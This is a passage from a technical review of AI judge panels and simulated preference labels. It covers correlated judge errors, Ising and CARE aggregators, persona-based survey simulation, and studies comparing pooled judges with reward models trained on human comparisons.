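A low average correlation doesn't prove a panel is safe, either. Hossain and colleagues kept ten judges' votes fixed and reversed some of the reference labels, choosing pairs on which a position-biased subgroup had strongly supported the losing answer. With 20% of labels reversed, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority was right on only 79% of the pairs where the judges agreed most strongly. A developer who looked only at the effective number would have thought the panel had improved.

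### Preference leakage and related judges

Shared errors can also favour particular language models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes judges that prefer answers from "student" models trained on text those judges generated. The bias was larger for smaller students and hardest to detect on subjective questions. People have no reason to share this preference, so it is a problem for any developer who uses related models to write training answers and judge the results.

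Kim and colleagues show how a judge can favour some models even without preferring a familiar style. They used one model's answers as the answer key for marking others. Whenever the judge and another model made the same mistake, the judge marked it as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

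A judge might give more support to models from its own family simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore holds the candidate fixed and tests whether it gets more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges. No judge in that study evaluates its own answers, which separates family preference from ordinary self-preference.

The bias doesn't always show up. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports on an AI coach for dental hygiene, for which developers trained two small models on answers written by Claude. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's answers, the scores it gave them should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to full size. No measure showed this rise for both small models. But the test could have missed a bias already present at 1,000 examples.

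When scoring a model, *CoEval* (2026) drops every judge from the same company. This stops judges from directly favouring their own company's models, but the remaining judges can still share mistakes, as Claude and Gemini did in Kohli's panel.

### Modelling the links between judges

If judges' errors are linked, an aggregator can try to model the links. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring particles tend to line up. Let J_j be 1 if judge j votes for label 1 and 0 otherwise. When the true label is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

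exp( Σ_j h_j^y J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk^y J_j J_k ).

The number h_j^y sets how readily judge j votes 1. The *coupling* W_jk^y is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together and negative if they tend not to. If every coupling is zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

Dividing the probability of the votes under label 1 by their probability under label 0, and taking logarithms, gives the log-odds of label 1:

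b + Σ_j (h_j^1 − h_j^0) J_j + Σ_{j<k} (W_jk^1 − W_jk^0) J_j J_k,

where b is a constant. The last sum counts pairs of votes. If the couplings are the same under both labels, every term in it is zero, and the best rule is an ordinary weighted vote. The couplings still affect what the weights should be. In the opening example, each of the three copies should get a third of the weight that the model would get on its own. A method that assumes independence gives each copy the full weight.

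Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case with three judges in which the correct probability of label 1, given the votes, is 0.038. A rule that assumes the judges err independently gives 0.968, even though it uses each judge's true error rates. The case is extreme because two of the judges are wrong more often than right.

#### Why more judges may not help

Their theorems also cover judges that are individually better than chance. Suppose that when the true label is 0, 30% of a very large panel votes 1. When the true label is 1, 90% votes 1 on four-fifths of items, but on the other fifth a shared mistake leaves only 10% voting 1. Each judge is then right 70% of the time when the true label is 0 and 74% of the time when it is 1.

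An independence-based rule treats a 10% share as overwhelming evidence for label 0, so it is wrong on a fifth of the items whose true label is 1, however many judges the developer adds. The best rule gets these items right, because a true 0 produces a 30% share, not a 10% one. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in a class of Ising models like this one, the best rule's error falls to zero as the panel grows, while the independence-based rule's error does not.

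This result is less relevant to preference pairs, because it holds only when the couplings between judges differ between the two labels. A developer can assign the names A and B at random, regardless of the order in which judges see the answers. Swapping the names then reverses every vote but leaves the couplings unchanged, so the couplings must be the same whether A or B is better. In that case, the best rule within the Ising model is a weighted vote.

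Shared errors can still produce false confidence. If most of a panel backs the wrong answer on a fifth of pairs, a lopsided vote is right only 80% of the time, and no rule based on the votes alone can do better. A rule that assumes the judges err independently would still report near certainty.

#### Results on three tasks

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is correct. All the aggregators learned only from the judges' votes. The table gives the percentage of labels each aggregator got right.

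| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, shared couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Summaries | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

Most of the improvement over the weighted vote comes from modeling links between judges at all, and separate couplings add another 2 to 4 points. This seems to conflict with Kohli, who concludes that better aggregation cannot make up for correlated judges. Kohli's most reliable alternatives to majority voting, including the Dawid–Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. But those methods don't model links between judges. Kohli also tried weights based on error correlations, which closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on another dataset.

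The Ising results are encouraging for yes-or-no labels, but none of the three tasks involves predicting which of two answers people prefer, and the main comparison doesn't include the best single judge.

### CARE: separating quality from shared biases

The Ising model describes which judges vote together but doesn't identify the cause. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for the causes. They assume that judges' scores reflect both the hidden quality of an answer and one or more *confounders*, other influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

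The method starts with a table of scores that has one row per answer and one column per judge. From this it computes the *precision matrix*, the inverse of the covariance matrix, whose entries describe how two judges' scores are related once the other judges' scores are known. CARE then splits the matrix into two parts:

Θ = S − L.

S has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model. L represents influences that affect many judges and has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors account for all of it. S and L are fitted to reproduce Θ as closely as possible, with a penalty on non-zero entries in S and on the number and strength of factors in L.

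Each factor in L comes with a list of *loadings*, which show how strongly the factor affects each judge. One version of CARE, called CARE-SVD, picks one factor to represent quality and uses its loadings to weight the judges' scores. A second version, CARE-Tensor, suits verdicts and choices. It uses S to sort the judges into three groups with few links between them, then examines how scores from all three groups vary together. These three-way patterns can reveal hidden factors that correlations between pairs of judges leave ambiguous.

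Zhao and colleagues used between 11 and 20 small open-weight judges on 12 datasets. Their headline result is that CARE-SVD reduced error by 26.8% compared with majority voting on UltraFeedback. Majority voting is a weak method for numerical ratings, and the reduction compared with a plain average was about 9%. UltraFeedback's ratings come partly from GPT-4, so the result partly measures agreement with another language model.

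The results on preference pairs bear more directly on replacing human comparisons. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Plain average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| SHP | 63.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| PKU, better answer | 72.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer answer | 71.7 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

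CARE-Tensor beats the average on all five, while CARE-SVD falls below it on three. The method doesn't need labels in principle, but the researchers chose its settings using a labeled validation set of 15% of the data.

#### Is the strongest factor quality?

The scores alone don't show which factor represents quality. By default, CARE chooses the strongest factor, on the assumption that quality affects all judges while biases are weaker or affect only a few.

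Zhao and colleagues tested this on six rating datasets by treating each factor in turn as quality. The strongest factor gave the lowest error on all six, but two of them had no second factor to compare it with. In another test, they added a simple program that scored answers by length to a panel of language models and human raters. The program had a loading of 0.10 on the strongest factor and 0.74 on the second, while the human raters had loadings of about 0.34 and 0.07. CARE therefore separated length from quality as intended. However, only a minority of the panel had this bias, since most of its language models showed little preference for longer answers.

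The rule can fail if all the judges share a bias that people lack. Suppose every judge's score is 0.5 times quality plus 0.8 times length plus some noise, with quality and length unrelated and each having a variance of 1. The covariance between any two judges is then 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89. CARE would find a single strong factor that correlates 0.85 with length and only 0.53 with quality. If the judges instead gave quality a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.5, the covariance would still be 0.89. The scores would show the same pattern in both cases, so a developer could not tell from them alone which case applied. The AI judges in Ai and colleagues' advertising study are a real example of a shared bias.

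Zhao and colleagues saw a similar failure in their own simulations when they made most of the scores depend only on a confounder. As the confounder's influence grew, the accuracy of CARE-SVD and the simpler methods fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but they gave it the correct grouping of judges and used a small labelled sample to identify which of its components represented quality.

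They acknowledge that the default rule may not hold and offer two alternatives. One is to prefer a factor that affects the competent judges broadly and about equally. This would rule out a bias confined to a few judges, but a bias common to all of them would meet this criterion as easily as quality does. The other is to have people rate a small set of answers and choose the factor that agrees best with their ratings.

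Human ratings supply information that the judges' scores lack, so using them to choose the quality factor works well when CARE has found separate factors for quality and bias. It isn't enough when every judge mixes the two in the same proportions, as in the length example, because CARE then finds only one factor. The ratings would still reveal the problem, since they would agree poorly with that factor. To correct it, the developer would need either a direct measure of the bias, such as a word count, or a judge that doesn't share it.

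## How closely simulated preference labels match people

Language models can agree with each other without agreeing with people, so a developer who wants to train on simulated preference labels needs evidence that people would have given similar ones. Simulated labels can also match people's labels in one respect but not in another.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer answer B and the other 40 prefer answer A. A model that always labels the pair "B" matches 60 people, but its labels show no disagreement. Now suppose a developer instead uses 100 personas, one for each person. Sixty choose B and 40 choose A, but each persona's choice is unrelated to the choice of the person it stands for. These labels reproduce the 60–40 split, yet on average they match only 52 people (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), fewer than the model that always labels the pair "B".

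To pick the more popular answer, a developer only needs simulated labels that match the majority preference. Training a reward model also requires labels that reflect how divided people are, because a 60–40 split implies a Bradley–Terry score difference of 0.41, while unanimous labels push the two scores as far apart as training allows. An assistant that adapts to its user needs labels that match that user's own preferences.

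Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, make a similar distinction for synthetic survey respondents, language models that answer questionnaires as if they were people. In their framework, a match on the average is no evidence about the spread. A synthetic respondent can also be too consistent, since people sometimes change their answers when a survey repeats or reorders its questions. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, ran eleven kinds of test on nine models and found that success in one area did not establish success in the others. More detailed profiles improved predictions for some models and worsened them for others. Several researchers on both papers work for Artificial Societies, a company that works on synthetic respondents, so they have little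 commercial reason to exaggerate these failures.

### Agreement on clear-cut pairs

Simulated labels can match human ones almost perfectly when the difference between two answers is clear. For Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues had both human annotators and the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct score how well each answer met a particular user's stated needs. The model and the annotators favoured the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. They favoured opposite answers in nine pairs, and agreed on 99.7% of the pairs that neither scored as a tie.

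But these pairs were easy by design, because the researchers had a language model write one answer to meet the user's needs and the other to avoid them. On a scale from 1 to 5 for meeting those needs, annotators rated the first kind of answer about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. When annotators criticised an answer, the researchers regenerated it until a final human checker accepted it, which probably removed many of the ambiguous cases.

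The annotators and Qwen also had a written list of what the user wanted. The 97.5% therefore measures how well a model can check an answer against a list, which is easier than working out what someone wants. Gemini 3 Flash picked the intended answer in 98% to 99% of pairs with the list, but in only 72% to 76% without the list or any other information about the user. Even the lower figures may overstate its ability, because it also wrote the answers.

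Qwen also scored the preferred answers and the others closer together than people did. With all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the preferred answers 0.97 on average and the others 0.12, a gap of 0.85. Qwen's averages were 0.86 and 0.39, a gap of 0.47. This difference would matter only to a developer who trained on the scores rather than on the choices alone.

The mix of easy and hard pairs can change an agreement figure a lot. Suppose a model matches people on 98% of clear-cut pairs and 60% of close ones. If seven pairs in ten are close, its overall agreement drops to 71%. Developers who train a language model often compare several answers from one model to the same prompt. Many of those answers will be similar, so a test full of clear-cut pairs is a poor guide to how well the developers' labels would match people's preferences.

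### Experts' judgements of research proposals

Models can also do badly on pairs that people find fairly clear. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals (unrelated to the graphic design dataset of the same name). Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

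The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers reported strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions, 68% for confident judgements after them, and 77% for the final 92 pairs. The human labels were therefore much noisier than those in Personalized RewardBench, even after this filtering.

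The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, though both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The benchmark therefore can't reliably rank the models, and even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance.

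Fable 5 was more accurate (69%) on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. Baig, Joren and Benton found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models put too much weight on how well each one answered it. They think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

That gap is approximate. To estimate the 77%, Baig, Joren and Benton drew a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, so the two scores could come from different people. When a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs of proposals. One reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time, estimating that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used very little text to reason.

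A model that fails to predict experts' preferences doesn't necessarily have worse judgement than they do. *TasteVal* (2026) scores judgements about research against experimental results instead of expert opinion, and its best model beats the expert baseline. A developer choosing experiments might reasonably prefer that model's advice, but its choices would still be poor substitutes for experts' labels for modelling what experts prefer.

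### Synthetic survey respondents

Much of the research on imitating people with language models is based on surveys of attitudes and choices, not ratings of AI answers, so its figures don't carry over directly to preference labels. However, it tests the same basic step as persona labelling, in which a developer describes a person and asks a model to answer as that person would.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, November 2026) compared people's real survey answers with the answers two language models gave in their place. The researchers took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and wrote a profile of each one from that person's own survey data. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions in the role of each person.

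They also estimated the *conditional mean*, the average answer among people with a given profile. The table shows how closely each set of answers correlated with this average and with the matched individuals' answers.

| Answers from | Correlation with the conditional mean | Correlation with the matched person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| The people themselves | 0.44 | – |

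For a given profile, the models' answers were closer to the typical answer than real people's answers were. This makes the models useful for estimating averages but poor substitutes for individuals. The correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 are better than they look because people who share a profile still disagree. Even the average answer for each profile (the conditional mean) would correlate only about 0.44 with individual answers, and no method that uses only the profile could do much better.

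#### Too little variation within a profile

Synthetic respondents with the same profile are much more alike than real people with the same profile. Suchecki and Florès measured how much variation in answers the profiles explained, as a share of the total variation in people's answers. The share was 0.19 for people, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini, so the models exaggerated the differences between types of people.

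Asking a model the same question repeatedly didn't solve this, because its answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with the same profile. The models' answers to different questions were also too closely linked. People's answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, compared with about five for the models, so a synthetic respondent's views on a few subjects predicted its other views better than a real person's would.

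If persona labels behave in the same way, generating more of them won't reproduce the disagreement in a population. Lawyers disagree about which answer is better, but a thousand labels from one lawyer persona may mostly repeat one opinion. Adding biographical detail may not help either. Suchecki and Florès warn that it may make the answers more predictable without making them more like a particular person's.

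#### Choices between two profiles

Conjoint experiments are closer in form to human comparisons because respondents repeatedly choose between two profiles, such as two immigrants or two political candidates. The profiles' features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, September 2026) reports a preregistered attempt to reproduce six published conjoint studies with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each synthetic respondent had the demographic details of a real one and saw the same profiles.

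In all 13 experimental set-ups, each feature made up a similar share of the models' choices and of people's choices. This test is easy to pass, because even a respondent who chose at random would pick each feature about as often as it appeared. The researchers' standard for individual choices was an F1 score above 0.7 (F1 measures classification accuracy, and 1 is perfect). No combination of model and set-up that they could test met it. That standard may be hard to meet, since people don't always repeat their own choices.

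The models often got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. Their average error was frequently above 0.05, about as large as a typical effect in this kind of experiment. Results for subgroups were less reliable than overall results, and switching models often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would explain.

Hung and colleagues treat their overall results as an upper bound, because the models may have seen the published studies during training. But they chose affordable models, so stronger ones might do better.

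Other results for averages are more encouraging. Suchecki and Florès describe earlier work on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. Synthetic respondents reproduced people's ranking of the products by purchase intent about 90% as reliably as people did when surveyed again. A developer who needs only a rough ranking of options may therefore get good results from a method that can't predict individual choices.

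### Predicting one annotator's choices

*PERSONAJUDGE*, published in July 2026, tests how well individual people's preferences between AI answers can be predicted. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Some judged which answer was more helpful, some judged which was more harmless, and ten did both. Each annotator made 100 judgements for each quality they assessed, 4,200 in total, and could choose A, B or neutral.

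The researchers showed a language model between one and eight of an annotator's own judgements, rather than an invented biography. In some versions, they added a log of the annotator's clicks and other actions, a transcript of the annotator explaining the decision while watching a replay, or both. The model then predicted the annotator's choices on 60 other pairs. The researchers tested four models with four kinds of information and four numbers of examples, making 64 settings.

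| Method | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Models with no information about the person | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| Average of all 64 settings | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| Recommended setting | 0.581 | 0.558 |

The recommended setting uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the annotator's explanations. It was 9.9 percentage points more accurate on harmlessness and 5.8 points more accurate on helpfulness than the same model without information about the annotator. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best of 64 settings using the same pairs they used to measure its accuracy.

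Some of the improvement came from information about the individual annotator. When the researchers replaced an annotator's examples with someone else's, average accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Explanations helped most, while click logs made predictions less accurate than those based on judgements alone. But explanations took annotators about five times as long to provide, which reduces the savings from simulating people's preferences.

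A much simpler method, which ignores the answers and always predicts the annotator's most common label, did about as well on average. Averaged over its settings, the language model method was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Predictions were especially poor when an annotator disagreed with the majority, which happened on 20.2% of harmlessness items and 23.3% of helpfulness items. In these cases, the method predicted the annotator's label 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. The researchers see this as evidence of real information about individuals, because predicting the majority label would never be right in these cases. However, random guessing among three labels would be right 33.3% of the time, so the amount of information seems small.

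Accuracy also varied between annotators, from 0.386 to 0.655 on helpfulness. People who often chose neutral or often disagreed with others were harder to predict. Simulation therefore worked best for people with views close to the consensus, whose individual labels add the least.

It is hard to say how much room for improvement remains, because the annotators didn't judge the same pairs twice and nobody knows how often they would have agreed with themselves. The four models are also old by the standards of late 2026. However, the models were given real examples of each annotator's decisions, which a model doesn't have when it imitates an invented student or lawyer.

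### When one language model predicts another

These problems are easy to miss when language models supply both an aggregator's inputs and its labels. In the 14-persona experiment, for example, the aggregator could predict the persona ratings well by capturing what people value or by capturing model preferences that people don't share.

Suppose the judges and the labelling model all prefer answers with headings. Both the judges' scores and the simulated labels will then be higher for those answers. The aggregator learns this relationship, and its accuracy improves on new answers too, because the same model labels the test set. Held-out test data can detect overfitting, but it can't reveal a preference that affects both the training and test labels. Generating more labels doesn't reveal it either.

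This makes the evaluation circular. A high score shows that some language models can predict another, but the developer wanted to know whether they can predict people's preferences. Using a different company's model for the labels would remove some shared preferences, but Kohli's panel showed that models from different families also make many of the same errors. Shared biases make the aggregator look better because they make the labels easier for the judges to predict.

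### How much a good fit guarantees

Suppose an aggregator has a correlation of *a* with the simulated labels, and the simulated labels have a correlation of *b* with human labels. The aggregator's correlation with the human labels, *r*, must then satisfy

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The best aggregator in the 14-persona experiment had an R² of 0.578, which implies a correlation of at least about 0.76 with the persona ratings. The study had no human labels, so we don't know how closely the persona ratings correlate with people's. If that correlation were 0.6, for example, the aggregator's correlation with people's ratings could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.98 (0.456 ± 0.520).

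The formula comes from treating correlations as cosines of angles. A correlation of 0.76 between the aggregator and the simulated labels corresponds to an angle of 40.5°, and a correlation of 0.6 between the simulated labels and people corresponds to 53.1°. The angle between the aggregator and people can range from the difference of these angles, 12.6°, to their sum, 93.7°, so their correlation is between −0.06 and 0.98.

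An aggregator can fit simulated labels well and still fail to predict people's preferences. Suppose each simulated label is 0.6 times what people prefer plus 0.8 times how heavily formatted the answer is, where the two are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The simulated labels then have a correlation of 0.6 with people's preferences. One aggregator responds only to formatting, and has a correlation of 0.8 with the simulated labels and zero with people's preferences. A second gives people's preferences a weight of 0.976 and formatting a weight of 0.218, and has a correlation of 0.76 with the labels and 0.98 with people's preferences. A developer who chose between them by their fit to the simulated labels would choose the first.

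The extremes are unlikely in practice. If the aggregator's errors in predicting the simulated labels are unrelated to how people depart from those labels, *r* is ab, or about 0.46. Suchecki and Florès's results fit this pattern. Gemini's correlation with the conditional mean was 0.59, and the conditional mean's correlation with individuals was about 0.44. Their product is 0.26, close to the 0.28 measured between Gemini and individuals. This makes sense because Gemini saw only the person's profile. Errors are much more likely to be related when the aggregator and the labelling model both depend on language models' reactions to the same answer.

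Better simulated labels narrow the range only slowly. If *a* is 0.76, *b* must be above 0.65 to guarantee a positive correlation with people, and about 0.94 to guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5.

The two correlations can also show that the models share something besides the recorded human preferences. If those preferences were the only link between the aggregator and the simulated labels, *a* would equal *r* times *b*, so it could never be larger than *b*. In the example, *a* is 0.76 and *b* is 0.6, so there must be another link. It could be a bias, such as a tendency to score answers with headings higher, or real quality that a single person's noisy label fails to capture. Averaging several people's labels for each answer would help distinguish these explanations, because it removes much of the noise but leaves the models' shared bias in place.

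## Tests of pooled judges against models trained on human comparisons

A developer who has human comparisons can train a reward model on them or use them to combine AI judges. Few studies have tested both methods on equal terms to see which better predicts people's choices.

### What a fair comparison needs

Pooled judges and reward models should predict the same held-out human labels, with the same rule for ties. Accuracy figures from different datasets aren't comparable, because some pairs are much easier to predict than others.

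Both sides should also have equal access to human training data. If a reward model trained on 4,000 human comparisons beats judges combined without any, the cause could be the method or the data. Fitting the judges' weights to the same 4,000 comparisons would remove the difference in data. Sprejer and colleagues compared their aggregator only with single judges, averages and linear fits, so their study can't show how it would perform against a reward model.

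Training on data from the same source as the test also lets a model learn that source's quirks. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026, *Opening LLM Judges*) tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while a rule that always picked the shorter answer matched 79.9%. The researchers then trained a small classifier on each judge's internal activations, using human labels from the same benchmark. These classifiers averaged 84.6%, but only 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The human labels therefore helped the classifiers recognise better answers, but much of the gain came from cues such as length.

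### Eight judges and a small trained model

In September 2026, Ai and colleagues tested a pool of judges on the narrow question of where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. They matched each of 258 real conversations with a relevant advertisement and made four versions of the answer, with the advertisement before it, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators judged all six pairs of versions, both with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored.

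The annotators answered six questions about each pair, including which version read more smoothly, which advertisement they would be more likely to click, and which version they preferred overall. They could answer A, B or tie. This produced 258 × 6 × 2 × 6 = 18,576 judgements.

Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same questions without training on the task. The researchers also used DPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the judgements from about four-fifths of the conversations. The table gives the percentage of annotators' answers that each method predicted correctly on the remaining conversations. Random guessing would score about 33%.

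| Method | With sponsorship label | Without label |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 48.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50.3 (GPT-5.4) |
| Majority vote of eight judges | 47.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5 | 55.8 |

Qwen3-8B was worse than all eight judges before training but better than all of them afterwards. The trained model beat the judges' majority vote by 2.7 points with the label and 5.3 points without it. The vote did about as well as the best single judge, which is still useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which judge is best.

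The reported p-value of 0.004 overstates the certainty of the smaller lead, because the statistical test treats about 3,700 test items as independent when they come from about 52 conversations. It is also unclear how much better any method could do, because only one person answered each question and the benchmark does not measure how often a second person would agree.

#### Where the trained model gained

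Much of the trained model's advantage came from recognising ties. Without the sponsorship label, it predicted 52.5% of the annotators' ties, while GPT-5.4 predicted 3.3%. When annotators picked a version, GPT-5.4 picked the same one about 60% of the time and the trained model about 56%. GPT-5.4 might not keep this lead if ties weren't allowed, because the trained model would have to pick a version wherever it had wrongly predicted a tie, and some of those picks would be right.

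The results also varied by question. With the label, GPT-5.4 was slightly better than the trained model at predicting overall preference (55.1% to 53.6%), and five of the judges were better at predicting which version read more smoothly. The trained model did better on clicks (50.2% to 44.8% for the best judge). Without the label, it also did better on overall preference (59.1% to 55.3%).

#### Unstable verdicts and a shared preference

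Ai and colleagues also showed each judge the same pairs with the two versions swapped. A consistent judge would switch its answer between A and B and leave ties unchanged. On average, the judges were inconsistent on 28.9% of the questions with the label and 33.9% without it. The most consistent judge, Grok 4.1, was inconsistent on 24.4% across both conditions. When asked which version they preferred overall, six of the eight judges favoured whichever came second. The majority vote used one verdict from each judge per item, so it did little to correct this. Asking each judge in both orders would have been a stronger test of pooling.

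The judges agreed with each other only moderately. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.40 with the label and 0.38 without it. They clearly shared one preference, even though judges that disagree this much might be expected to correct each other's mistakes. The study doesn't report how correlated their errors were, so the panel's effective number of judges is unknown.

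The researchers used Davidson's tie model to estimate how much people and judges liked each position. The scores for the four positions sum to 1, so each would score 0.25 if placement made no difference. The table shows the overall preference scores for the two later positions.

| | Late in answer, no label | After answer, no label | Late in answer, with label | After answer, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
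| People | 0.352 | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.364 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.176 | 0.688 | 0.049 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.236 | 0.549 | 0.059 | 0.838 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.260 | 0.405 | 0.068 | 0.720 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.371 | 0.330 | 0.250 | 0.460 |

With the label, people and all eight judges liked the advertisement best after the answer, but the judges' preference was stronger. Leaving aside ties and presentation order, Claude's scores imply that it would choose this position over the late one 95% of the time, compared with 59% for people. Some of this gap is to be expected because the human scores combine people who disagree, so even a judge that matched the typical person would seem to have a stronger preference.

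Without the label, however, people preferred the late position, while seven of the eight judges still preferred the end. A company relying on these judges would have missed that the best position depends on disclosure, and adding more judges with the same preference wouldn't have helped.

Several judges were also wrong about how clicks relate to preference. In 75% of cases without the label, excluding ties, people said they would click the advertisement in the version they preferred. The figure was 37% for GPT-5.4 and 15% for Llama 4 Maverick.

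#### What this test leaves open

The study shows that a plain vote of untrained judges did worse than a model trained on human judgements from the same benchmark, but not how well the judges would have done with weights fitted to those judgements. A fitted aggregator could have given more weight to the better judges and learned to predict a tie when they were evenly split, which might have reduced the trained model's advantage.

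A majority vote can also do much worse than its best member. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tested 13 small models on RewardBench 2, using three ways of prompting a model as a judge and a fourth method, FLIP. A majority vote over all four methods averaged 20.4%, compared with 34.5% for FLIP alone.

The trained model had an advantage because it was trained and tested on the same kind of advertisement in the same four positions. The annotators were a small group (the paper reports 12 in one place and about 30 in another), so the model was probably also trained on answers from some of the people whose answers it later predicted. A useful baseline would make predictions using only how popular each position was in the training data. If this baseline did nearly as well, the trained model might have learned little beyond which positions were popular.

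The trained model was also a judge that chose between versions, not a reward model that scores one answer at a time. Placing advertisements is a narrow task, so the results may not carry over to choices between answers that differ in content.

### Votes on working websites

Chi and colleagues (October 2026) also tested single prompted judges, with no training on the task, on the same website votes as their reward model. Gemini 3 Flash did best among the judges, predicting 69.1% of the votes when it had the websites' code and recordings of an agent using them. The paper gives the reward model's best accuracy as 70.2% in one place and 70.8% in another, so the reward model led by either 1.1 or 1.7 points.

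Gemini 3 Flash gained more than this from seeing recordings as well as code. It predicted 65.6% of the votes from the code alone and 69.1% with the recordings. The other judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, didn't benefit from them. The researchers chose both judges partly for their low cost and didn't combine them, so a stronger judge or a pool of judges might have closed the gap.

In one way, this test was harder for the trained model than the advertising test. The model was trained only on comparisons made before the test votes, so it had to judge websites made by newer and more capable models than those in its training data. Developers face the same problem when they use a reward model trained on last month's answers to score this month's.

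### Where pooled judges win

Judges seem to do best when one answer is objectively correct but identifying it takes work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares its best reward model (8 billion parameters) with a pool of all the language models that helped label its training data. The pool combined repeated verdicts from each model. The table gives both scores on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pooled judges | Reward model |
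|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (votes from Chatbot Arena) | 75.7 | 79.8 |
| RewardBench | 93.9 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| RMB | 82.6 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| JudgeBench | 87.8 | 83.4 |

The pool won on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, which use problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics, code and difficult knowledge questions. The paper attributes this pattern to the reward model being better at subjective tasks. This explanation fits PPE Preference, where the labels are human votes, but not RM-Bench, where the reward model led by 7 points even though many of the worse answers contain deliberate factual errors. Another possible reason is that a judge can work through a problem before giving its verdict, while this kind of reward model must score the answer in a single pass.

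The reward model also wasn't independent of the pool, because the pool's judges had labelled much of its training data, with guidance from human labels. Its lead therefore shows that a model can outperform the judges it learned from when people help to choose and correct its training data, but not that human comparisons alone would have been enough.

Data from Cao and colleagues also suggest that human preferences and correctness need different treatment. Their fitted attribute weights predicted human votes from MT-Bench better than the judge's own overall verdict for all 21 judges, but did worse than the verdict on JudgeBench for 12 of the 21. Kimi K3, for example, gained 8.4 points on MT-Bench and lost 13.0 on JudgeBench. When a judge has worked out the right answer, replacing its verdict with a weighted sum of qualities may discard that information. However, overfitting could also explain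 some of the loss, because JudgeBench had only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, compared with 2,317 for MT-Bench.

### Close to the training data and far from it

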